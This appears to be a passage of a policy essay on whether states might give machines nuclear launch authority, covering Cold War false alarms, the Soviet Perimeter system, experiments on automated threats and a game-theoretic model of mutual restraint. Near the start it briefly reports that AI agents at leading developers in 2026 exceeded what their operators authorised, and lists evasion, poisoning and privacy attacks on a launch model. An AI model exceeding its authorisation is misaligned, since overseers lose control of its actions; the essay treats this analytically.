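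Attackers make the problem worse because they look for inputs that nobody tested. The Generation lists four kinds of attack on machine learning identified by the US standards agency: evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse. Privacy attacks seem especially dangerous for a launch mechanism, since they could reveal what would trigger it. An evasion attack, which feeds misleading data to a finished model, could then supply that trigger, or hide a real attack from the model. According to AI Frontiers, AI must be able to resist such manipulation before it can be trusted with nuclear decisions, and this has been very hard to achieve.

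In 2026, AI agents at leading developers went beyond what their operators had authorised. This shows that skilled engineers can fail to keep capable agents within bounds. A military system might be much narrower and more isolated, so it would not necessarily fail in the same way.

### Better sensors or machine launch

People make mistakes too, which is a fair objection to relying on them. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) reconstructs the June alarms almost minute by minute and concludes that a human in the loop guarantees very little. The officers could see that the sensors had detected nothing, yet they gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers. Podvig finds no reasonable explanation for the threat assessment conference, and he doubts that anyone should have sent bomber crews to their aircraft on 6 June, when everybody knew the system was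 producing errors. The checklists had no entry for distrusting the system, and nobody felt able to add one.

Better software might well help. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a Northrop Grumman project that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones, or detect a faulty sensor. A program that compared the sensors with the screens would probably have caught the 1980 fault at once. Signature matching would not have helped in March 1980, because those missiles were real and the question was where they were going and why. Agahi also distinguishes detecting a launch from knowing that it is a threat.

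All of this supports improving warning systems, which a state can do without giving the software launch authority. In the peacetime example, a tenfold cut in false alarms would make half of all alarms real. That would greatly help an officer deciding whether to wake a general, but it would still be far too unreliable a basis for firing missiles. For 99% of alarms to be real, the system could give only one false alarm in about a billion days, or 2.7 million years.

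The case for machine launch holds only if the person adds nothing or makes things worse. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) offers a way to examine this, using a method from reactor safety. It proposes that states agree on a ceiling for the risk of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million per year, and use an "event tree" to multiply the chances that each safeguard fails. At the false-alarm rate used above, a false alarm occurs in about 1 year in 2,700. Suppose automatic checks miss 1 in 100 of these, and officers then miss 1 in 100 of those that get through. The risk of an accidental launch is then about 1 in 27 million per year, which is below the ceiling. Without the officers, it is about 1 in 270,000 per year, more than 30 times the ceiling.

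The officers' check can work even if they are no better than the machine, as long as they make different mistakes. Podvig worries that they may not, because people who watch the machine's output tend to repeat its errors. Saltini and Pan also concede that nobody may be able to estimate such risks with confidence. The officers may also hesitate during a real attack, which matters most to a state that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders within minutes.

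### When the military runs the risk

A state may have good reasons for caution that its armed forces do not act on. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues this in *The Limits of Safety*, which the National Security Archive summarises. He treats the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as "normal accidents", which complex systems produce sooner or later, and argues that they could have ended badly under worse conditions. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, for example, nervous officers might have launched the bombers. He also argues that defence officials are reluctant to learn from such failures, and instead blame a cheap chip or a careless individual and persuade themselves that the system is foolproof.

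Much evidence supports this. Before November 1979, NORAD asked for a separate computer for testing, but a "lack of funds" meant it did not get one until after the alarms. Hart and Goldwater found that nobody had kept records of false data from computer faults before June 1980, although NORAD thought they occurred two or three times a year. Three Air Force commands shared the management of the warning system, and a fourth developed its equipment. The Pentagon bought the computers under the same rules as payroll computers. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, recommended freeing NORAD from standard military computers and software that could not meet its needs. On the Soviet side, Petrov believed that investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat for equipment that had been rushed into service.

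An organisation can also do its job well while putting other people at risk. Strategic Air Command had to keep its bombers from being destroyed on the ground, so it started their engines at the first sign of trouble. Hart and Goldwater called this precaution prudent. But journalists asked at the time what would happen if Soviet officers saw an American alert on their warning systems and reacted. A US defence official could only say that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

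Sagan's argument is consistent with a state having its own reasons to keep control, and the officers of 1979 and 1980 showed no wish to launch. But it casts doubt on whether those reasons influence the people who write the checklists and set the budgets. A general who wanted to give a machine launch authority would need approval from the president, who would probably refuse. Adopting a faster warning program, with one fewer person checking its output, might not require approval from anyone outside the service.

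Secrecy makes this harder to correct. In June 1980 Brown told Carter that the Pentagon would be "brutally honest internally" but must make its repairs with "a minimum of publicity". The public learned of the first false alarm in that series, on 28 May, only when the National Security Archive published Brown's memorandum in 2012.

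## Why a state might want a mechanism it cannot recall

Premise 3 of the argument for restraint is that an uncontrolled launch mechanism is worth less than the risk it brings, or that the state can get the same benefit more safely. A government might disagree because it expects a surprise attack to kill everyone who can order retaliation, and wants to retaliate anyway. It might also want to make a threat that no sensible leader would carry out, and to convince its rival that no leader will decide whether to carry it out.

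The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called the Dead Hand, because it feared a strike that would wipe out its leadership. As far as outsiders know, no state has built an automated launch system to make its threats more believable, but recent experiments suggest that doing so might have some effect.

### Perimeter, step by step

Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe, as David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, told Daily Kos (2009). Perimeter entered service in January 1985. The nuclear strategy expert Bruce Blair had once been an American missile launch officer. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, pieced the system together from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. Later accounts, including the summary by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, add some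 details:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a message to a radio bunker. It contains part of the codes that normally stop lower ranks from launching missiles, and without it the bunker can't order anything.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil by measuring ground shock, radiation and air pressure.
3. If they detect explosions, the system checks its lines to the leadership. If the lines still work and no further sign of attack appears for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, because living leaders can give the order themselves.
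4. If the lines are dead, launch authority passes to the duty officers in the bunker.
5. The officers launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and broadcast the launch order, and the missiles that receive it take off without any action by their own crews.

Blair describes a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart and noticed nothing unusual. The General Staff had switched the system on from a simulated war room in Leningrad. A radio station near Moscow then sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a long-range missile there, which launched toward a target area in Kamchatka. The test showed that the relay worked, but no observer could have told from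 the two launches whether a person had approved the first.

In an ordinary launch, local crews can refuse to turn their keys. Perimeter bypassed those crews, so the bunker crew were the last people who could stop a launch.

### The version without a crew

Analysts disagree about how much the crew had to do. In 1993 Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. By 2007 he was calling the system semi-automatic, and Pavel Podvig also thinks it needed a human decision.

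The best evidence that Soviet engineers designed a fully automatic version comes from a Pentagon contractor's interviews with former Soviet officials in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), which the National Security Archive published in 2009. Viktor Surikov, who had been deputy director of a missile research institute, said that he and his staff had designed a trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors that would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. His director and the party secretary for the arms industry approved it. Marshal Akhromeev, apparently while he was chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of Varfolomei Korobushin, a general he trusted, and it "was never realized".

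Oddly, Korobushin himself had first told Hines that the system existed. In 1992 he described it as automatically launching all the missiles even if every leader and command centre was gone. Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the party leadership on strategic weapons, said something of the kind was working by the early 1980s but leaders had to switch it on by hand. These accounts are compatible if the bunker and the command rockets went into service but the trigger that needed no crew did not. That seems the most likely reading, though the evidence is thin. Hines wrote up the Surikov interview from notes, and he and his colleagues warn that many of the Soviet officials were uncomfortable being questioned at all.

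Hines's notes give no reason for Akhromeev's decision. Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said in 1992 that the military had considered automatic triggers too dangerous, and that efficient early warning and missiles kept readier to launch had made them unnecessary. If he was right, the Soviet Union still accepted some risk, because a state that relies on early warning and high readiness may launch in response to a false alarm.

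The crew was a real safeguard, though perhaps a weak one. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes Hoffman's book, which says the officers could launch if they had permission in advance, if seismic sensors had detected nuclear strikes and if all communications were lost. By then they would be sealed in a bunker and would know almost nothing except what the sensors had detected. The journalist Thompson (2009) asked Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who had worked on the system, whether any officer in that position would follow the checklist. "I cannot say if I would push the button," Yarynich replied. His doubt would reassure anyone worried about a mistaken launch, but it might also encourage an enemy planning a decapitating strike.

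Perimeter with a crew is a form of pre-delegation in which sensors trigger the handover of authority. As with any pre-delegated authority, leaders can't withdraw it once communications fail, so the mechanism is uncontrolled even though a person makes the final decision.

### How a dead hand could prevent a war

Perimeter also had a purpose that counts against the argument for restraint. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's view that the Soviets "also built the system to deter themselves". A leader who hears that missiles are on the way has a few minutes to choose between firing in response to what may be a false alarm and losing the chance to fire. He could instead switch on Perimeter and wait. If the alarm was false, as it was in 1983, there would be no explosions and the system would not launch.

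A state that switched from launch on warning to a system like this might therefore run a smaller risk of accidental war. But the reduction in risk comes from waiting for actual explosions, which a state can do without removing the crew.

Waiting also works only if enough missiles survive the attack, and Perimeter protected only the launch order. Surikov told Hines that knowledgeable Soviet leaders had not believed that their communications, launchers and missiles could absorb an attack and respond effectively, "if at all". He said their basic plan was therefore to strike first, with launching during an American attack as a much less attractive fallback. Some Russian officers seem to have kept this doubt. In November 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said that Russia had modernised Perimeter. He also said, in the same news report translated in the blog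 post *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, that Russia would have to give up its doctrine of retaliation and plan to strike first if the United States put missiles in Europe.

### The case for an American dead hand

The United States dealt with the same fear mostly by relying on people. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions are nearly the same as Perimeter's, but an officer checked them instead of a machine.

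Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that this might no longer be enough because of "attack-time compression", the shrinking time available to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch, far sooner than a long-range ballistic missile. Stealthy cruise missiles might destroy parts of the command system before anyone detected them. The president could then be unable to make a considered decision and send the order in time.

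Lowther and McGiffin considered three other options before AI. The United States could help its forces survive a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains, but it would have to accept many American deaths before it responded. It could strike first whenever intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, a policy they called antithetical to American values. Or it could place its own fast weapons close to its rivals, in the hope that mutual fear would lead to an arms control agreement.

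Their remaining option was "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The system would detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin stressed that this would be far more than a dead man's switch, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

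That difference makes their proposed system much more dangerous than Perimeter. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else. The proposed system could launch before anything had exploded, so a convincing false alarm could start a war even if the leaders were alive and able to communicate.

They were also less confident than their title suggests. They conceded that a system cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as it can with Go, and that AI "is no panacea". They thought AI might ease the time problem only "to a small degree", and said they cared more that their country address the problem than which option it chose.

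O'Brien (2019) replied within a month in *Whither Skynet?*, arguing that the threat had changed little. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower on a long route, so leaders would have more time. The Poseidon torpedo could wreck a port but could not reach the headquarters of Strategic Command in Nebraska. Submarines off the American coast could hit Washington with cruise missiles, as they already could in the Cold War. O'Brien thought that Russia had built the new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences.

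His other objection was that the system, unlike a Go program, would not have complete and reliable information. In a crisis, an enemy would feed false data to American sensors, and once fighting began it would attack the sensors and the networks that connect them. A system that reacted to every gap in the data would be dangerous, but one that ignored the gaps might miss the sudden attack it was built for, and would then be no better than the people it replaced.

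O'Brien clearly has the stronger argument for the United States. He concedes that Washington is vulnerable, but an attack on it would leave the missile submarines at sea untouched. Lowther and McGiffin say very little about these submarines. O'Brien also lists cheaper ways to keep someone in command, such as mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. Submarine captains could also carry a version of Britain's "letters of last resort", sealed orders from the prime minister that each captain opens if the government has been destroyed.

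### States that doubt their second strike

A state without such submarines can't give O'Brien's answer. In *A stable nuclear future?* (2019), Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued that countries are more likely to use risky forms of automation when they fear that a first strike would leave them unable to retaliate.

Suppose, for illustration, that a state faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of a surprise attack each year, and that an automatic retaliation system would halve that chance. The system would then prevent one war every 2,000 years on average. If it fired by mistake once every 2,700 years, the false-alarm rate in the earlier example, it would prevent slightly more wars than it caused. Now suppose the state has submarines, and the chance of a surprise attack is only 1 in 100,000 per year. Halving that chance would prevent one war every 200,000 years, so the system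 would cause more than 70 times as many wars as it prevented.

The result of this calculation depends on its estimates, and leaders who fear losing their ability to retaliate probably overestimate the chance of attack. It also depends on the system's design. A system that is off in peacetime and launches only after real explosions would misfire far less often than one that launches on warning, so it could look worthwhile to a state facing a smaller threat.

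North Korea seems to fit the hypothesis because its arsenal is small, one man has all the authority over it, and South Korea has said it would target the North's leadership in response to a nuclear attack. In September 2022 North Korea's parliament adopted a law that gives Kim Jong Un, as president of state affairs, all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. Under the same article, if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system for those weapons, a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance.

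The law does not mention a computer, so "automatically" could mean that officers must fire without waiting for further orders, which would be pre-delegation. The condition is also looser than Perimeter's, because the command system need only be in danger and the attack that endangers it need not be nuclear. A conventional missile that hit a command bunker might be enough. The person or machine applying the rule would have to judge what counted as danger. Unlike the Soviet Union, North Korea published its rule, presumably to deter its enemies from killing Kim.

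The history of other states fits the hypothesis less well. Lowther and McGiffin describe the Soviet Union as the only country that pursued an automated command system for nuclear weapons, and it had one of the two largest arsenals. China, India and Pakistan all had far smaller forces for years and, as far as anyone has shown, did not automate retaliation. An insecure second strike may tempt a state to automate, but it evidently doesn't determine whether the state does so. Some of these states may also have lacked the technology.

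A state that fears a surprise attack has to make sure that enough of its weapons would survive and that someone or something could order their use.

| Option | Do enough weapons survive? | Can retaliation follow if the leaders die? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines at sea | Very likely | Only if captains have orders for that case | Expensive, and captains may lose contact |
| Mobile land launchers | Probably, if dispersed in time | Only if crews have orders for that case | Expensive, and harder to guard than silos |
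| Pre-delegation | No help | Yes | An officer may fire without good reason |
| Dead hand with a crew | No help | Yes, if the crew agrees | Leaders cannot stop it once communications fail |
| Dead hand without a crew | No help | Yes, if the sensors and rockets work | Nobody can correct a mistake |

Submarines and mobile launchers protect weapons from attack, but they don't settle who would order a launch if the country's leaders were killed. A dead hand solves only that problem, and pre-delegation, which authorizes officers in advance to launch, solves it without new technology. A government choosing between a dead hand and pre-delegation is therefore deciding whether to trust a machine more than its own officers.

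Some governments might want a mechanism they cannot recall. A dictator who fears a coup, for example, will not want several generals to hold launch authority. Sensors that transfer the authority only after nuclear explosions and a total loss of communications would keep it from those generals in peacetime. The machinery in the Soviet Perimeter system was arguably as much a means of restraining officers as of avenging leaders. This is probably the best argument for including a machine at all, but it only supports using one to withhold launch authority until those conditions are met, with a person still making the final decision.

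### Throwing away the steering wheel

A state with perfectly safe submarines might still want a launch machine to make threats. Suppose it wants to stop a rival from helping a small ally. It can threaten nuclear war, but carrying out the threat would invite its own destruction, so the rival may not believe the threat. President de Gaulle raised the same problem when he doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

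Thomas Schelling described nuclear confrontations as a competition in taking risks. He imagined two climbers roped together on a mountain. If one threatens to jump unless the other gives in, the other may not believe him, since both would die. But if he moves around near the edge, both might fall without either deciding to, so the other has a reason to give in now. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

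He also used the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose a driver gains 1 if only the other swerves, loses 1 if only he swerves, gets 0 if both swerve, and loses 100 in a crash. Let *p* be the probability he assigns to the other driver going straight. Going straight is then worth (1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 1 − 101*p*, and swerving is worth −*p*, so swerving is better whenever *p* is above 1 per cent.

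One driver can raise *p* to 100 per cent by throwing his steering wheel out of the window. He wins if the other driver sees him do it and still has time to swerve. If the other driver is looking away, or has just thrown out his own wheel, they crash. With these payoffs he doesn't need certainty, because a 2 per cent chance that he won't swerve would be enough.

Schwartz and Horowitz apply this to automated launch. Leaders can commit themselves in other ways, such as making public threats, keeping forces on high alert or giving authority to junior officers. But unless something breaks, a person still has to decide to fire, and may refuse because it would be suicidal. A computer would fire regardless of the consequences unless its programmers made it account for them, so a threat of automated launch might be easier to believe.

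### Testing the threat on the British public and Parliament

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments with preregistered hypotheses. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain would be obliged to help defend it. Everyone first read a version in which Vladimir Putin did not mention nuclear weapons. He warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia, and added that Russian radars and satellites could detect such attacks.

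The participants then read a version in which Russia explicitly threatened that, at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft, it would immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. In one form, Putin kept the decision to launch. In the other, he announced that AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both forms, British and American intelligence confirmed that he had given the order. In the automated form, they also confirmed that the system was on.

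The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the British public, about 400 for each form of the explicit threat. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. It dropped the sentences stating outright whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because they might have exaggerated the contrast. The third, in October 2024, had 117 Members of Parliament, who read both forms in random order.

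In the first experiment, 35 per cent of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the vague warning, and 56 per cent thought so after an explicit threat. The explicit threat also reduced support for using missiles and aircraft from 54 to 45 per cent. The effect on MPs was smaller. Their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 34.3 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent after an explicit threat that left the decision to Putin, and 39.1 per cent after one in which he automated it.

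The table compares the automated threat with the one in which Putin kept the decision.

| Participants | Is the threat more believable? | Are people less willing to defy it? | Do they fear an accident more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | Yes, by over 12 percentage points | Yes: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | Yes, by over 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Yes | Slightly, but not statistically significant | Yes |
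| 117 MPs | No: 0.6 points, not significant | Yes: support for defying it was about 9 points lower | No: 1.6 points, not significant |

In theory, automation works by making the threat easier to believe. The results for MPs do not fit this theory well, because the MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat even though they did not find it more believable. Even in the first experiment, credibility accounted for only a little over a quarter of the effect on willingness to defy. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their own estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that an MP might find it easier to explain to voters why the country had backed down from such an unprecedented threat.

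The effect on MPs is also fragile. It was 0.18 points on the seven-point scale, with a p-value of about 0.04, but the test appears to have been one-sided, checking only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, putting it above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The 9-point difference, with a p-value of about 0.01, would still be significant.

Explicit threats also produced a backlash among the public, who saw Russia as more threatening, were more willing to raise defence spending significantly and were less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. This backlash was not significantly worse when the explicit threat was automated than when it was under Putin's control. Schwartz and Horowitz think there may have been little room for it to get worse, since people already felt very threatened. They did not ask the MPs about this because they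 could put only a few questions to them. They also point out that a leader might benefit from such a threat at once, while the rival's new weapons would take years to arrive.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents might help the side making the threat, because a frightened target may back down. That follows only if backing down removes the danger. If the computer might misfire whether or not NATO stays out of Estonia, staying out doesn't make NATO any safer from an accident unless Russia then switches the system off.

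The main limitation of the experiments is that they measured how targets of a threat react, not whether a leader would want to hand the decision to a machine or whether his generals would let him. A 9-point benefit among British MPs would have to outweigh the risk of an accidental nuclear war and the loss of a power that leaders value. Schwartz and Horowitz say that their findings do not suggest that states should adopt such systems. The participants also had nothing at stake, and a real cabinet could consult allies, advisers and its own intelligence.

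### Whether anyone would believe in the machine

Participants in the experiments read that the machine existed and was running, but a real rival would have to find this out. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt on this point could weaken the threat, and leave the question for future research.

A retaliatory system can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and it is unclear how much Washington knew about Perimeter. The Soviet Union kept the system secret, and when Thompson asked former senior American officials about it in 2009, they said they had never heard of it. James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, told him he hoped the Soviets had been "more sensible than that". Lowther and McGiffin, however, claim that Washington did learn of Perimeter and signalled that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. Both accounts could be true if few people knew. Either way, Moscow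 did not use Perimeter as a threat during the Cold War, though even a secret system could have ensured retaliation and helped Soviet leaders to wait.

The closest thing to an open threat came in the summer of 2025, when the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev referred to the Dead Hand in a quarrel with Donald Trump on social media. On 1 August Trump announced that he had responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev did not command the weapons, so the episode is weak evidence of how a government would react to a serious announcement from Putin.

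Even a leader who seriously announced that his machine was irrevocable would struggle to prove it, because he could have secretly kept an off switch. If his rivals believe him, he gets the benefit of the threat without the danger and has no reason to give up the switch. If they assume that every leader keeps one, giving it up gains him nothing. The threat is therefore a reason to build a truly irrevocable machine only if he can show his rivals that it has no switch.

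To show them that, he would have to let them examine the machine, and they could then learn how to set it off or disable it. According to Thompson, the Soviets kept Perimeter secret partly because they feared the Americans would disable it. They had reason to worry. In war games cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, many players who could hack their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with that ability went on to launch a nuclear attack.

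## When a shared interest is enough to sustain restraint

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that enemies have a common interest in avoiding a war that neither wants. They defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that served this interest, including unwritten restraint. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth also count unwritten restraint as arms control, but they think rivals usually compete and that arms control of any kind is the exception.

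A shared interest in restraint can fail because of the security dilemma, in which a state that makes itself safer makes its rivals less safe. The rivals respond, and everyone can end up worse off even if nobody wanted to attack. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. An automatic launch system is hard to classify. A state might build one only to guarantee retaliation, but its rival might suspect it was meant to launch on warning or back up threats.

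Arthur Stein, in *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982), distinguished dilemmas of common interests from dilemmas of common aversions. In a dilemma of common interests, each of two states does better by acting independently, but both would be better off if neither did. Any agreement needs policing because both are tempted to cheat. In a dilemma of common aversions, the states agree only on an outcome they want to avoid, like drivers who need to pick the same side of the road to avoid a collision. Such an agreement mostly enforces itself, because a driver who breaks it is likely to crash.

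Each government has to decide whether to install a mechanism that has some benefit and some risk, and part of the risk falls on its rival. The problem is therefore not simply a common aversion, even though no government wants a weapon to fire unintentionally.

### A model with two states

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Two rival states each decide whether to give a machine launch authority. The machine gives its owner a benefit *b*, such as surer retaliation after a decapitating strike. The expected loss from accidents is *c* for the owner and *d* for the rival, whose cities the missiles would hit.

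If neither state automates, both score 0. A state that automates alone scores *b* − *c*, and its rival scores −*d*. If both automate, each scores *b* − *c* − *d*. The table shows one state's scores when *c* is 6 and *d* is 5.

| Benefit *b* | Neither automates | Only this state does | Only the rival does | Both do | Stable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −2 | −5 | −7 | Neither automates |
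| 8 | 0 | +2 | −5 | −3 | Both automate and are worse off |
| 12 | 0 | +6 | −5 | +1 | Both automate and are better off |
| 4, or 8 if the rival automates | 0 | −2 | −5 | −3 | Both automate, or neither does |

In the first three rows, automating changes a state's score by *b* − *c*, whatever the rival does. The loss *d* comes from the rival's machine, and a state can't avoid it by giving up its own. Each state therefore compares *b* with *c* and ignores the harm it does to the other.

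When *b* is 4, restraint is self-enforcing. Even a state that discovered its rival had automated would lose another 2 by automating too. By O'Brien's argument, the United States is roughly in this position, since its submarines already provide most of what the machine would.

When *b* is 8, each state gains 2 by automating, whether or not the other does. Both therefore automate, and each scores −3 instead of the 0 it would score if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a form of what Stein calls a dilemma of common interests. Avoiding this outcome is worth 3 to each state, but that shared interest isn't enough to sustain restraint.

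The shared interest disappears once *b* is greater than *c* + *d*, which is 11. If *b* is 12, both states automate, and each is 1 better off than if neither had. Two governments that each expected the other to try to kill its leaders might be in this position. Other countries would still want a ban, since they would share the danger and get none of the benefit.

Rivals may also value the machine differently. Suppose a state with secure submarines has a *b* of 4, and its rival, which fears decapitation, has a *b* of 12. The first state holds back and the second automates, so the second gains 6 and the first loses 5. The first could offer a concession in return for restraint, but it wouldn't give up more than 5, and the second would want at least 6. If the second state's *b* were 10, it would accept anything above 4, and the two could make a deal. This assumes that a concession is worth as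 much to the state that receives it as the other state loses by making it. A believable promise not to target the rival's leaders might be a small sacrifice for the first state and worth a great deal to the second.

### When the benefit depends on the rival

The first three cases leave out the fear of falling behind, which Su and colleagues think may push states towards automation. In the fourth case, the machine is worth 4 to a state if its rival has not automated and 8 if it has, perhaps because the rival's forces would then respond faster.

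A state facing a restrained rival loses 2 points by automating, so mutual restraint is stable. A state facing an automated rival scores −3 if it automates too and −5 if it doesn't, so mutual automation is also stable. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but once both have automated, neither wants to be the first to dismantle its automated system.

Jervis illustrated this kind of problem with a story from Rousseau. Several hunters surround a stag, and if they all stay in place they will all eat well. But a hunter who thinks another is about to chase a passing hare will chase it himself. The hunt can fail even though every hunter preferred the stag.

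The outcome therefore depends on what each state believes about the other. Let *q* be the probability a state assigns to its rival automating. The machine's expected benefit is 4 + 4*q* and its accident risk *c* is 6, so automating is worthwhile if *q* is above 50 per cent. If the state underestimates its accident risk and puts *c* at 5, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. The loss *d* doesn't affect the threshold, because automating doesn't make the rival's machine less dangerous.

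Each government also has to guess what the other believes. A state that would not otherwise automate first might do so because it thinks its rival is about to conclude, wrongly, that the state has already automated.

Restraint is harder to sustain with more rivals. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, casts doubt on whether Cold War arms control can be adapted to three nuclear peers. Suppose that one automated rival is enough to raise *b* to 8, and that China sees a 30 per cent chance that the United States will automate and an independent 30 per cent chance that Russia will. The chance that at least one will automate is 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent, just above the threshold. China could therefore decide to automate even if it thought each rival would probably hold back.

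The model can also produce a dilemma of common aversions. An accidental launch is more likely to end in disaster if the other side retaliates automatically, so *c* might rise when both states automate. Suppose *b* stays at 8 but *c* rises from 6 to 9 in that case. A state that automates alone still gains 2, but if both automate, each scores −6. A state facing an automated rival would then do better to hold back and accept −5. Both want to avoid mutual automation, but each would prefer that the other hold back. This is the game of chicken again, in which a state benefits from automating first and making sure its rival knows.

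### What a state needs to know about its rival

In the first case, verification doesn't affect the decision, because nothing a state could learn about its rival would make automating worthwhile. The state might still want to know about a rival's machine, for instance to avoid exercises that could trigger it. In the third case, verification is useless because neither state wants an agreement.

In the second case, an agreement depends on verification, because each state gains 2 by cheating. Suppose the scores are yearly, and a state that discovers cheating responds by automating permanently. This threat is believable, since automating is in that state's interest anyway. The cheating state gains 2 a year until it is discovered and loses 3 a year afterwards. If its government values each year at 90 per cent of the year before, any yearly chance of discovery above about 7 per cent will deter it.

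That looks achievable, but it depends on the government caring about the future. A government that fears it won't survive a crisis might value next year only half as much as this year. The chance of discovery would then have to be above 67 per cent to deter it. If it valued next year less than 40 per cent as much as this year, even certain discovery would not deter it. The agreement would be weakest in a crisis, when an accidental launch would probably be most dangerous.

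The fourth case needs less evidence, because neither state gains by automating while its rival holds back. Each government only has to persuade the other that the chance it will automate is below 50 per cent. A promise is weak evidence even of that, because a state that had secretly decided to automate would also promise restraint, since it would score −2 if its rival held back and −3 if the rival automated too.

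*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how states can make such promises more believable. It is about how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival, but much of the theory applies here. One method is "tying hands", which means attaching a penalty to breaking a promise. For example, a leader might make the promise publicly so that voters and other governments will hold the leader to it. In the second case, the penalty would have to be above 2.

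Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. If the software is secret, voters and foreign governments might never learn of the breach. Patell and Guest also warn that a government's aims can change when its personnel do. A rival may trust the current president and still worry that the next one could order engineers to install something different.

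They call their other method a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes it difficult or impossible for a state to break its promise later. For a launch system, this would probably mean changing the hardware.

### Inspection that helps an attacker

States often refuse inspections that could let rivals check their promises. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An inspection must reveal enough to assure the rival that the state is complying, but not so much that the rival could use the information to attack, and sometimes no inspection can do both.

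One case Coe and Vaynman study is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors looking for hidden weapons had to investigate the security services hiding them, but those services also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States wanted to overthrow. Coe and Vaynman argue that the same trade-off undermined arms control between the great powers before the Second World War and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

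In the second and fourth cases of the model, mutual restraint is worth 3 more to each state than mutual automation, so neither would accept inspections that it expected to reduce its security by more than 3. Inspections could also make the machine more attractive. Much of *b* comes from the fear of decapitation, and this fear will grow if an enemy's inspectors have learned where the communication lines run. If inspections raised *b* from 8 to 12, the states would no longer have a shared interest in restraint.

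Physical weapons can sometimes be checked without revealing much. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, and experts could check the reading against an objective standard.

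Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no equivalent test. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a neural network is doing by studying its internal parts, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept.

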